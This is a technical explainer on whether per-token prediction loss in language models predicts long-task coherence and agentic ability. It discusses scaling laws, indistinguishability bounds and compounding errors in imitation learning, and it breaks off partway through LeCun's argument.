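# Whether per-token prediction loss captures long-horizon coherence and agency

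## How prediction loss is computed and what an agent does differently

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Developers first train it to predict existing text, often trillions of words, and track its progress by its prediction loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Companies now also run these models as agents that write and test software, search the web and finish jobs that would take a person hours. Researchers disagree about how well prediction loss indicates a model's performance as an agent.

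The disagreement began to matter in practice in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss measurements and argued that AI developers should build shared safety standards on them. Twelve days later Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, replied with his own company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. If developers are to agree on such limits, it matters whether two models with the same loss are equally able to run a long job alone.

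### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "beautiful", which is one token, and the Dutch city name "Leiden", which is two, "Lei" and "den". At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one.

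To compute the loss, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes minus its natural logarithm, and averages over the text. Suppose the text is "She poured the tea into the", and the scoring starts at the fourth word:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability given to it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the | tea | 0.5 | 0.693 |
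| She poured the tea | into | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| She poured the tea into | the | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.7675. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2.15, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time. Either number can be computed from the other. OpenAI's charts show the loss under the name log-perplexity.

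The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "tea" half its probability after "She poured the", and "tea" came next, the loss is the same whether the other half went to "milk" and "wine" or to "parliament". Over a large body of text, the difference does affect the loss, because a model that puts probability on "parliament" has less left for "milk" when "milk" comes next.

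It is easy to conclude that a measure built from single tokens must be blind to anything longer. The chain rule of probability shows why this is too quick. For a text of n tokens,

ln P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The log-probability of the whole text is exactly the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. In the example, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the model gave that three-token continuation one chance in ten, and minus the logarithm of 0.1, divided by three, is again 0.7675. Nothing in the rule assumes that tokens are independent or that only nearby ones count. If a name in the last chapter of a novel depends on a clue in the first, a model that has both chapters in its input and makes the connection will have a lower loss at that name.

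The same sum measures compression. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) takes the logarithms to base 2, so the total is the number of bits needed to store the text for a reader who has the same model (3.32 bits for the three tokens above). This equivalence is why Pachocki can use "predictor" and "compressor" interchangeably.

Per-token losses are comparable only if the text and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are the same. A tokenizer that makes more and smaller pieces spreads the same total loss over more tokens. For comparisons across tokenizers, Van Duijn and colleagues recommend bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters. With their spaces, the three tokens take up 13 bytes, so their loss is about 0.26 bits per byte. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in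 pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI scored 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out code, meaning code from its own codebase that was not in the training data. The models were therefore scored on the same text, but not necessarily with the same tokenizer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

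No predictor can bring the loss down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Someone who knew the exact probability of every continuation would still not know whether she poured tea or milk. The part of the loss above this floor is the excess loss, and it is the only part that better training can remove. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. Then, on average,

loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), with KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

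The entropy, H(p), is the lowest possible average loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the extra average loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Suppose "tea" and "milk" are equally likely to come next, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average loss is 0.916 and the entropy is 0.693, so the KL divergence is 0.223.

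Researchers can only estimate the lowest loss a model could achieve on real code or English, so raw loss figures are hard to interpret. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 is a reduction of about six per cent, but if that minimum were 0.70, the fall would be half of the possible reduction.

### Whose text the model continues

During training, and whenever someone measures the loss, the model predicts each token from the true text before it, which is called teacher forcing. If the model puts most of its probability on the wrong token, its loss rises at that position, but the input still continues with the correct token. Measuring the loss doesn't require the model to choose a token. In free-running generation, which is how the model is used, it has to choose each token, usually by sampling from its probabilities, and it predicts the next token from text that includes its own earlier choices.

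Suppose a 40-line program sets `unit_price = 12` on line 3 and multiplies `unit_price` by a quantity on line 40. On line 3, a model gives the original name, `unit_price`, a probability of 0.98 and the misspelling `unit_prize` a probability of 0.02. Each name counts as one token here to keep the arithmetic simple.

Under teacher forcing, the loss at that token is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, which adds 0.00005 to the average over a 400-token file. The scorer then continues with the correct name in the context, so line 3 is correct when the model predicts line 40.

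In free-running generation, one run in fifty has `unit_prize` on line 3, and nobody corrects it. By line 40, the model has a context that never occurred when the loss was measured. If it writes `unit_price`, as the original author did, the program will crash because no variable has that name, even though the same choice would have had a low loss in the measurement. If it repeats the misspelling, the program will run, at least until another file refers to `unit_price`. If the model can edit what it has written, it can instead go back and correct line 3.

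The loss therefore weakly reflects the chance of a model's first mistake. It doesn't measure what the model does afterwards, because the model is always predicting the next token of text that someone else wrote. Held-out code written by people also contains mistakes, and a model gets some practice at continuing from those, but their kinds and frequency are typical of people. Exposure bias is the usual term for this mismatch between continuing other people's text and continuing its own, and for any harm the mismatch causes.

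Prediction loss would not measure how a model handles the consequences of its own actions even if the test text were complete records of agents at work, with every command and error message included. At each step, the scorer feeds in the recorded command and the recorded response to it, whatever the model itself would have done. If the model would have deleted the wrong folder at step 12, its loss is somewhat higher at that step, but the text it receives for step 13 comes from a run in which the folder was never deleted.

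If the excess loss were exactly zero, the model's probabilities would equal the true ones after every text that can occur, and its output would be statistically indistinguishable from real text, including the mistakes and corrections. Real models have some excess loss, and the average does not measure how much damage the remaining errors do over a long output.

### From base model to agent

Next-token training produces a base model, which continues text. A base model is a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a list in an exam paper. Post-training is everything that developers do to the model afterwards. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the usual sequence, which starts with finetuning on demonstrations of good answers. In this first step, the model is still trained to predict text that somebody else has written.

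In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own output, which is scored, and training makes higher-scoring output more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles or the answer is correct. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training favours those that did better than the rest. The model's attempts are free-running, meaning that it continues from its own earlier output. If it misspells a variable on line 3, the misspelling is still in the text it is continuing when it reaches line 40, and the score depends on how it handles the error.

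None of this affects the published loss figures, which describe base models. Kaplan says explicitly that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) roughly divides the contributions among prediction, which gives the model knowledge, post-training, which lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and calls it again. He adds that loss does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

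An agent is a model in such a harness, working towards a goal through many steps with tools and feedback. Loss is no use for grading an agent, so evaluators look at finished tasks. The best-known measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long, so it isn't dependable on them. The model itself may need far less time than the person, or more.

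### Where the views part

Handling long tasks takes several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. One is carrying out a plan of many steps, such as moving a company's records to a new database by backing them up, converting them, and then deleting the old copies. Another is recovering from its own errors, which means noticing that the conversion has garbled the dates, tracing the fault to a decision made an hour earlier, and undoing it. A model could be good at carrying out plans but very bad at fixing its errors, and nobody would find out until something went wrong. A third ability is acting autonomously, which means deciding what to do next without instructions and judging when the job is finished or when to stop and ask. Acting autonomously doesn't require planning, since a thermostat does it without a plan.

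There is no reason to expect loss to track all three abilities equally well. Finished programs and proofs often show plans carried through, so the text that models learn to predict contains many examples of planning. It contains fewer examples of repairs, since people tend to publish the corrected version. A time horizon alone cannot show which abilities loss tracks well, because a five-hour task may require all three and is scored only as a pass or fail.

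One view is that lower loss brings longer coherence, because predicting long texts well requires keeping track of the facts and intentions that run through them. Pachocki comes closest to this view when he writes that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence of a trained predictor. A second view is that errors compound in ways the loss doesn't measure, so a model with excellent predictions may still go astray when it has to build on its own output. The third view is that agency comes mostly from later training. Its defenders can point to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models highlighted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain was due to reinforcement learning.

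These views conflict on five points that evidence can address:

- How much of the loss depends on distant context. If very little does, a model could improve its loss a good deal without getting any better at keeping line 40 consistent with line 3.
- What models do when they continue from their own mistakes. Compounding requires that one slip makes the next more likely, and a model that notices and repairs its slips may escape it.
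- Whether next-token training can teach planning, given that the model always has the true text so far to lean on.
- Whether models with equal loss perform equally on long tasks. Where they don't, something other than prediction accounts for the difference.
- How agents fail on long tasks, and which of those failures a lower loss would cure.

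## The case that lower loss brings longer coherence

Pachocki writes that modern AI gets its intelligence from the simple process of training a predictor (or equivalently a compressor) on a very large body of data. AI systems also use many other techniques, but he thinks these mostly harness that intelligence rather than each supplying a particular capability, as in older software. He believes that anyone who wants to understand how AI advances should track how much compressors are improving.

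If he is right, long-horizon coherence should emerge as a by-product of better prediction, as grammar did. In the log of an engineer moving a company's records to a new database, a model that has learned only the syntax of commands can rule out misspelled ones. A better model predicts a backup before the conversion. A still better one predicts that the engineer will delete the old copy only if the backup succeeded, and the line showing whether it did may be 2,000 lines earlier. Each improvement lowers the loss. The easy improvements come first, so a model that has already learned the syntax has to improve in other ways, some of which involve keeping track of the engineer's plan.

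A model can also lower its loss in ways that have nothing to do with plans, such as memorising the names of more software libraries. Pachocki's claim is about intelligence in general, and applying it to long tasks requires assuming that a good part of the remaining gains in prediction lies in long-range structure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so if that assumption is right, coherence should be growing quickly.

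### Predicting people who have goals

People write most text to achieve something. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that training a model to predict text therefore encourages it to model the writers' goals, even though the training data doesn't label them. He claimed that models sometimes form rough, partial representations of what the author believes, wants and intends while predicting text, and that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what they write.

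Andreas built a small version of the problem, using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes but doesn't give the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them.

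The network can lower its loss by working out which type of author is writing. Suppose the two sets are equally large and have nothing in common. A network that ignores the author must spread its probability over both sets, while one that has recognised an A-type author can double the probability of every A-type proposition. This lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69, on each proposition that follows, so the total reduction grows with the length of the article.

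The trained network had learned to do this, and had learned that individual articles were consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself. Of the articles that Andreas sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to its average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

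He found the same pattern in an older experiment on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value.

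Both experiments support Andreas's mechanism, but a reviewer's attitude is much simpler than a plan. It stays the same throughout the text, as does the author's type in the encyclopedia. An engineer's intention changes as the work proceeds. For example, once the backup is complete, making another is a mistake. To follow a plan, a model has to keep track of what has been done as well as what the author wants.

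Andreas limited his argument by pointing out that the encyclopedia network has no beliefs of its own, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. It can imitate an author once the text so far suggests one. A model generating text also starts without any commitment, and each token it samples adds to the evidence about who is writing. In his example, a model that happens to write that rutabagas are sentient must then continue as an author who believes this. By the same logic, an agent that has made a careless edit would then continue as a careless author.

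### How long model text can pass for human

None of this gives a length. To get one, imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. She is an ideal judge, who knows the exact probability that human writers and the model each give to every continuation. Suppose that at some point people write "however" with probability 0.02 and the model writes it with probability 0.04. If "however" comes next, her odds that the author is human fall by half. Each token multiplies the odds in this way, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

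ln [P(text | human) / P(text | model)] = Σ ln [p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) / q(xᵢ | earlier tokens)]

Here p is the human probability and q the model's. If the author is in fact human, the average of each term is the KL divergence at that position, and the average over all positions is the excess loss per token. Call it d. For a text of k tokens,

KL(human‖model) = k × d

So the judge's evidence grows at a rate of d per token. To go from even odds to 100 to 1, she needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms), which takes 4.6/d tokens on average. Halving the excess loss d therefore doubles the length over which the text passes for human. She needs 460 tokens, about a page, at an excess loss of 0.01, and 4,600 tokens, the length of a short scientific paper, at 0.001.

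Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derived the same relation with a threshold of 10 to 1, which takes 2.3 nats and so halves all these lengths. He also pointed out that the judge's running total behaves like a random walk with drift, moving up and down as it slowly gets further from zero. The judge may therefore identify the author of a particular text much sooner or later than average.

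Developers measure loss on human text, so d is the rate at which human text reveals that a person wrote it. For an agent, the more relevant rate is how fast the model's own text reveals that a model wrote it. Liu treats the two rates as equal when the model is close to human, which is reasonable if the differences are small everywhere but can fail if they are concentrated. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at each token, it puts a probability of 0.001 on something no person would ever write, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. Its excess loss is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, and the formula gives 4,600 tokens. But in the model's own output, an impossible token appears after 1,000 tokens on average, and the judge needs only one to identify the model. Halving the error rate would still double the length, but the length is less than a quarter of the formula's estimate.

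The excess loss is also hard to know because the floor is an estimate. Liu cites a fit that put the floor for one family of models at 1.69 nats per token, with no error bars. If a model's true excess loss is 0.01, an error of 0.6% in that floor is enough to make the estimated excess loss zero or twice the true figure. A fall in raw loss from 0.80 to 0.75 doubles the coherent length if the floor is 0.70 but adds only a fifth if it is 0.50.

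An agent has to get particular things right: the program must compile, and the converted dates must be correct. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the chance of any such event can differ between human text and model text:

|P(event | human) − P(event | model)| ≤ √(kd/2)

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a version of this for stretches of k tokens that begin anywhere in a real document. It is a strong kind of guarantee, because it covers every property of the text that one could check, including those nobody has thought of. But it weakens quickly with length:

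| Excess loss per token | Average tokens until the judge reaches 100 to 1 | Tokens over which no event's probability can differ by more than 10 percentage points | Tokens at which the bound reaches 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 200 | 20,000 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points, so the bound is useless at or beyond the lengths in the last column. At an excess loss of 0.001, that length is 2,000 tokens, long before the judge reaches odds of 100 to 1. To guarantee a gap of at most ten points over 4,600 tokens, the excess loss would have to be about 0.000004.

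The same inequality also supports the case for loss. If the probability of some event over k tokens differs by g between human text and a model's text, the model's excess loss per token must be at least 2g²/k. Suppose that 90% of the 1,000-token programs people write run, but only 50% of a model's do. Then g is 0.4, and the model's excess loss on such programs is at least 0.00032. A model therefore cannot fail over long stretches of the kind of text that developers score without raising its loss, though the increase may be too small to notice.

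### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this relation to forecast AI, a method that became known as the Direct Approach. They wanted an upper limit on the computing power needed to train a model that could take over a human task such as scientific research. Their central assumption was that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as good as the expert.

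The method starts with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. They used the law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are fitted constants. The loss never falls below E, however large N and D become. Barnett and Besiroglu took E to be the entropy of the text, which makes the sum of the other two terms the excess loss.

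They used the reasoning above to calculate, from the excess loss, how many tokens an ideal judge would need to tell the model's text from human text. They called this number the model's k-performance and illustrated it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program should play at about grandmaster level, because hardly any game lasts that long.

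Human judges are worse than an ideal judge at telling a model's text from a person's, since nobody knows exactly how often, for example, a given writer would use "however". Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a human judge learns less from each token by a constant factor, the slowdown, and so needs that many times as much text. If the slowdown is 50, a person needs 5,000 tokens to catch a model that an ideal judge would catch after 100. They proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown, but in the meantime they relied on colleagues' guesses, which put it between about 10 and 290.

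Liu tried to estimate how much more slowly people gather evidence than an ideal judge, using a 2023 online game called "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time. By Liu's count, each side had written 30 to 50 tokens, so the players gained 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. He estimated that an ideal judge of GPT-4 would have gained 0.14 nats per token, which makes people 5 to 14 times slower. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and the GPT-4 figure relies on a guess at its training compute, but it suggests that the colleagues' guesses were too high.

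The last step is to choose a length of text that corresponds to the task and solve for the compute. In Liu's version of the scaling law, excess loss falls in proportion to C^−0.154, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Doubling the length requires halving the excess loss, which requires about 90 times the compute. Ten times the length requires about three million times the compute.

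With exponents like these, small changes in the assumptions have enormous effects on the compute estimate. At Liu's figure of 0.14 for GPT-4, an ideal judge would reach odds of 10 to 1 after about 16 tokens, and a person with a slowdown of 50 would need 800. Keeping that person from reaching those odds before the end of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, would take some 300,000 times GPT-4's training compute. With a slowdown of 10, it would take about ten billion times GPT-4's training compute.

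Epoch AI, the research organisation where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, combined the method with projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. The resulting model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with "transformative" meaning a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Liu used the same relation between loss and length but assumed that the AI would be a scaled-up GPT. He estimated that a GPT able to write publishable science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP, and concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT. Since the same formula can support both conclusions, it does little to settle the dates.

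These numbers are now dated. They depend on a 2022 scaling law and on trends and opinions from 2023, and Epoch AI itself kept revising them. In July 2023 it lowered the estimated compute requirements, because the method gives an upper limit and there may be ways to automate good reasoning that need less compute than imitating people. That October it changed its assumptions about investment and algorithms, and in January 2024 it stopped conditioning the dates on transformative AI arriving this century. It also warned that the output did not represent its authors' all-things-considered views. Barnett and Besiroglu had called their estimate highly speculative from the start and said that the method had not yet been tested empirically.

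The Direct Approach claims that coherent length is inversely proportional to excess loss. This relation can hold even if the forecast based on it is wrong. It is exact for an ideal judge, given the right entropy, and approximate for any other judge.

### A theorem about long stretches of text

Pinsker's inequality becomes useless at long range unless the excess loss is almost zero. Cao and Vempala proved a result that holds even when the loss is far above its minimum. It assumes only that the model predicts as well as a network of its size can, and that a slightly larger network would predict hardly any better.

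Their theorem is about what they call a distinguisher, a yes-or-no test that takes a real document up to some point, together with the next k tokens. It might check whether the brackets in a piece of code match, or whether each line of a calculation follows from the one before. The model writes k tokens from each point in real documents, and the test's advantage is the average difference between how often it answers yes for the model's continuations and for the real ones. A test with an advantage of zero is no help in telling the two apart.

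The tests must be ones that a recurrent neural network can carry out, within a fixed limit on its size and running time. (A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries an internal state forward. Most large language models are transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens directly.) For any length k and any small number ε, minimising the loss produces a model against which no such test has an advantage above ε. The model is itself a recurrent network, and its size is at most proportional to

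(k²/ε⁴) × (s + k)

where s is the largest size allowed for a test. The length of the whole document doesn't appear in the formula. In k, the size grows at most as a cube, which is slow by the standards of such proofs.

The proof starts with a test that flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, with an advantage of a. Cao and Vempala showed that modifying the model to give less probability to continuations the test would flag lowers the loss by at least a²/4k per token, and that a slightly larger network can do this. So if the best slightly larger network improves the loss by less than ε²/4k, no test can have an advantage above ε. Nobody has to find the test or know what it would check. The loss cannot keep falling by that much forever, so if the developer picks the starting size at random from a wide enough range, two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 90%.

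This theorem is a serious answer to the suspicion that a model trained with a loss computed one token at a time cannot learn anything about longer stretches. During the test, the model writes all k tokens itself, including any mistakes, so the theorem covers free-running generation within the stretch. Cao and Vempala present it as an answer to the worry that errors accumulate.

How much the proof implies for real models depends on its assumptions. It assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss of all networks of its size, but actual training adjusts the parameters step by step and isn't guaranteed to find it. The proof also uses the average loss over the true distribution of documents, as if the supply of training text were unlimited, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text a developer would need.

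The differences in loss are also tiny. With k at 1,000 tokens and ε at 0.1, the stopping rule depends on an improvement of 0.0000025 nats per token, which a developer would need an enormous test set to measure. A company that sees its loss level off on an ordinary chart cannot infer that its model meets the theorem's condition.

The network stays fairly small, but the time it may need for each token grows exponentially with k, because the construction in the proof goes through every possible continuation of k tokens. Even with a vocabulary of two tokens, there are about 10³⁰ continuations of length 100. Cao and Vempala think this cannot be avoided for some texts, such as a list of numbers, each followed by its prime factors. A person can easily produce such a text by choosing the primes, multiplying them and writing the product before the factors. A model that writes from left to right has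 to start with the product and factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large enough numbers. Checking the answer is fast, because it only requires multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime.

Much ordinary writing has a milder form of this problem, because people don't write a document in the order others read it. A programmer adds a line at the top of a file after discovering, 300 lines down, that it is needed. To write that line when it comes up, a left-to-right model has to predict what the programmer found out by trial and error.

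Finally, each test starts from text that somebody else wrote, and the model may add k tokens of its own before the next test starts afresh. An agent gets no such fresh start, so after 50,000 tokens its context consists largely of its own work and the results. Setting k to the length of the whole run is possible, but then the size, the running time and the required precision all get worse. Results from imitation learning, which studies systems trained to copy an expert's actions, show how fast errors can grow without a fresh start.

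### Passing for human and finishing the task

Suppose a model's excess loss is 0.001, so that its text passes for human over 4,600 tokens. The inference that it can also do a job that takes 4,600 tokens is strongest for code. Whether a program runs depends only on its text and the machine, so a model whose programs match human ones closely enough must also match how often they run. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) states the assumption that being unable to tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a code repository is enough to show that the AI can program. OpenAI scores its models on its own code, so it is at least measuring prediction on text of this kind.

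For other jobs, success may not be visible in the text. A model could write the results section of a scientific paper that matches real papers in every statistical respect, although nobody had done the months of experiments it reports. Similarly, if the model writes both the commands and the responses in the engineer's log, the line "backup verified" would appear as often as it does in real logs, even though no backup exists. Connecting the model to a real database replaces the invented responses with real ones, but the model then has to handle responses that may be rare in its training data.

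A model that matches people also matches their failures. If half of the people who start a certain kind of repair give up and ask a colleague, a perfect predictor will also give up half the time. Barnett and Besiroglu avoid this problem by comparing the model with an expert at the task. The relevant loss is then the loss on experts' work at that task, which a company's average loss over general text or code may predict poorly.

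The gap between the two is widest for rare tasks. Suppose that one token in 10,000 of the scored text comes from database migrations, and that the model predicts those tokens very badly, with an excess loss of 1 nat per token. This adds only 0.0001 to the average. If the average excess loss is 0.001, the formula gives 4,600 tokens before the ideal judge reaches odds of 100 to 1, but on a migration she reaches them in five tokens. A few decisive tokens within a single text can also have little effect on the average if most of the others are easy.

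Cao and Vempala's theorem has the same weakness, because it averages a test's advantage over all starting points. A test that applies to one stretch in 10,000 can never have an advantage above 0.0001, even if the model fails it every time. Ruling out such failures would require lowering ε from, say, 0.1 to 0.0001, which would raise the limit on the model's size by a factor of at least 10¹². Real models may well need much less than the limit, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a model that does well on average to do well on a rare task.

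Defenders of loss can fairly reply that it should be measured on the right text. Barnett and Besiroglu meant their method to work for any task with its own scaling law, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it had used a law for internet text to make a forecast about scientific work. If a developer collected enough records of experts carrying out migrations, the excess loss on those records would be much more informative than the average loss on general text. But it would still be measured on steps that the experts took. Some of the tasks people most want agents to do are also new, so there are no records of them to collect.

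A model may also be able to do a task long before its text passes for human. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, where a program can be very strong and still play in a way that no human does, so they describe their method as an upper limit. The figure of 4,600 tokens of human-like text is therefore not an estimate of the longest job a model can finish, which may be much shorter or longer. The theory gives good reason to expect coherence to improve as loss falls, but it doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

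## The case that errors compound where loss cannot see them

The suspicion that small errors grow when a system continues from its own output predates large language models. It comes from imitation learning, where a robot or driving program has to act from wherever its last action left it.

### A driver who has never seen the edge of the road

Suppose someone learns to drive only from recordings of an expert who always keeps to the middle of the lane. In situations like those in the recordings, the learner chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction e of cases. One wrong turn of the wheel puts the car near the edge of the road, which the recordings never show. The learner doesn't know what to do there, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too.

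Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of copying an expert in this way can grow with the square of the length of the task. To see why, count one unit of cost for each wrong action in a drive of T steps. Until the first mistake, the learner is in situations that the expert also meets, so if the error rate is the same throughout, the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most e. A first mistake at step t can spoil that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Adding up over the whole drive gives

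extra cost ≤ e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = e × T(T + 1)/2

If mistakes are more likely early in the drive, the number of wrong actions can be higher than this, but it never exceeds eT². If somebody put the car back in the middle of the lane after every mistake, the number would be only eT. With e at 0.001 and T at 1,000, that is one wrong action, compared with a worst case of about 500.

Such growth can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example that Kääriäinen found in sequence prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a model that has to continue the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and looks only at the previous symbol. After one mistake, every symbol it writes is wrong until a second mistake puts it back in step. Suppose it errs once in 1,000 symbols when it reads the true sequence, as it does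 under teacher forcing. It will then average 0.1 errors in the first 100 symbols and 1 in the first 1,000. When it reads its own output instead, it will average 4.7 and 284.

### Corrections from the expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to record the expert's advice in the situations the learner gets into. Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), begins with ordinary training on the expert's recordings. Then the learner drives, and the expert notes what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, including these notes, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds, the data show how the expert would steer back from the edge of the road.

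To work out the cost, imagine that the expert takes over the wheel partway. Compare a drive in which the learner handles the first t steps with one in which the learner handles only t − 1. The two differ in who chooses the action at step t. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on, and let e now be the learner's error rate in the situations that the learner actually meets. Then handing over one more step costs at most u × e on average. Replacing the expert for the whole drive takes T such changes, so

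extra cost ≤ u × e × T

If the expert can get the car back to the middle within a few steps, u is small however long the drive is. With u at 3, e at 0.001 and T at 1,000, the extra cost is at most 3. On a cliff road, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the drive, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is eT² again. DAgger therefore helps most when errors are recoverable. Keeping e low is also harder than before, because the learner has to act correctly at the edge of the road as well as in the middle. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

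DAgger is harder to apply to language models, because an expert would have to say what comes next in every flawed draft. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) adds that an agent's action often proves right or wrong only much later, and that the expert, typically a larger model, also makes mistakes. Developers do use a close relative of DAgger called on-policy distillation. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes it as a method in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies the targets for each next token, given what the student has written so far. The older worry still applies to students that learn only from the teacher's text, and *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for reasoning models trained this way.

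### Exposure bias in text

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, brought the concern to text generation. They warned that errors could accumulate quickly when a model trained with teacher forcing generates from its own output. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gives the network its own sampled token with probability p at each training position and the true token otherwise, and p rises as training goes on. They reported improvements on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition.

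In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato and colleagues called the mismatch "exposure bias" and noted a flaw in this kind of mixing. Suppose the true sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". The next target is still the fifth word of the true sentence, so training pushes the network towards "I took a walk walk". A DAgger expert would have looked at what the network wrote and ended the sentence. Scheduled sampling exposes a model to its own mistakes but doesn't teach it how to continue from them. Ranzato and colleagues instead trained their network on a score for the whole output, an early use of reinforcement learning in text generation.

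People who train agents on demonstrations still face this problem. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, points out that the usual loss gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to an action or to filler in the agent's reasoning. A model could therefore lower its loss by predicting the filler better and still click the wrong button. In robotics, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low loss on held-out demonstrations doesn't guarantee success and recommends testing robots on full tasks.

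### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in 2023. In a post reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he defined e as the probability that a generated token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

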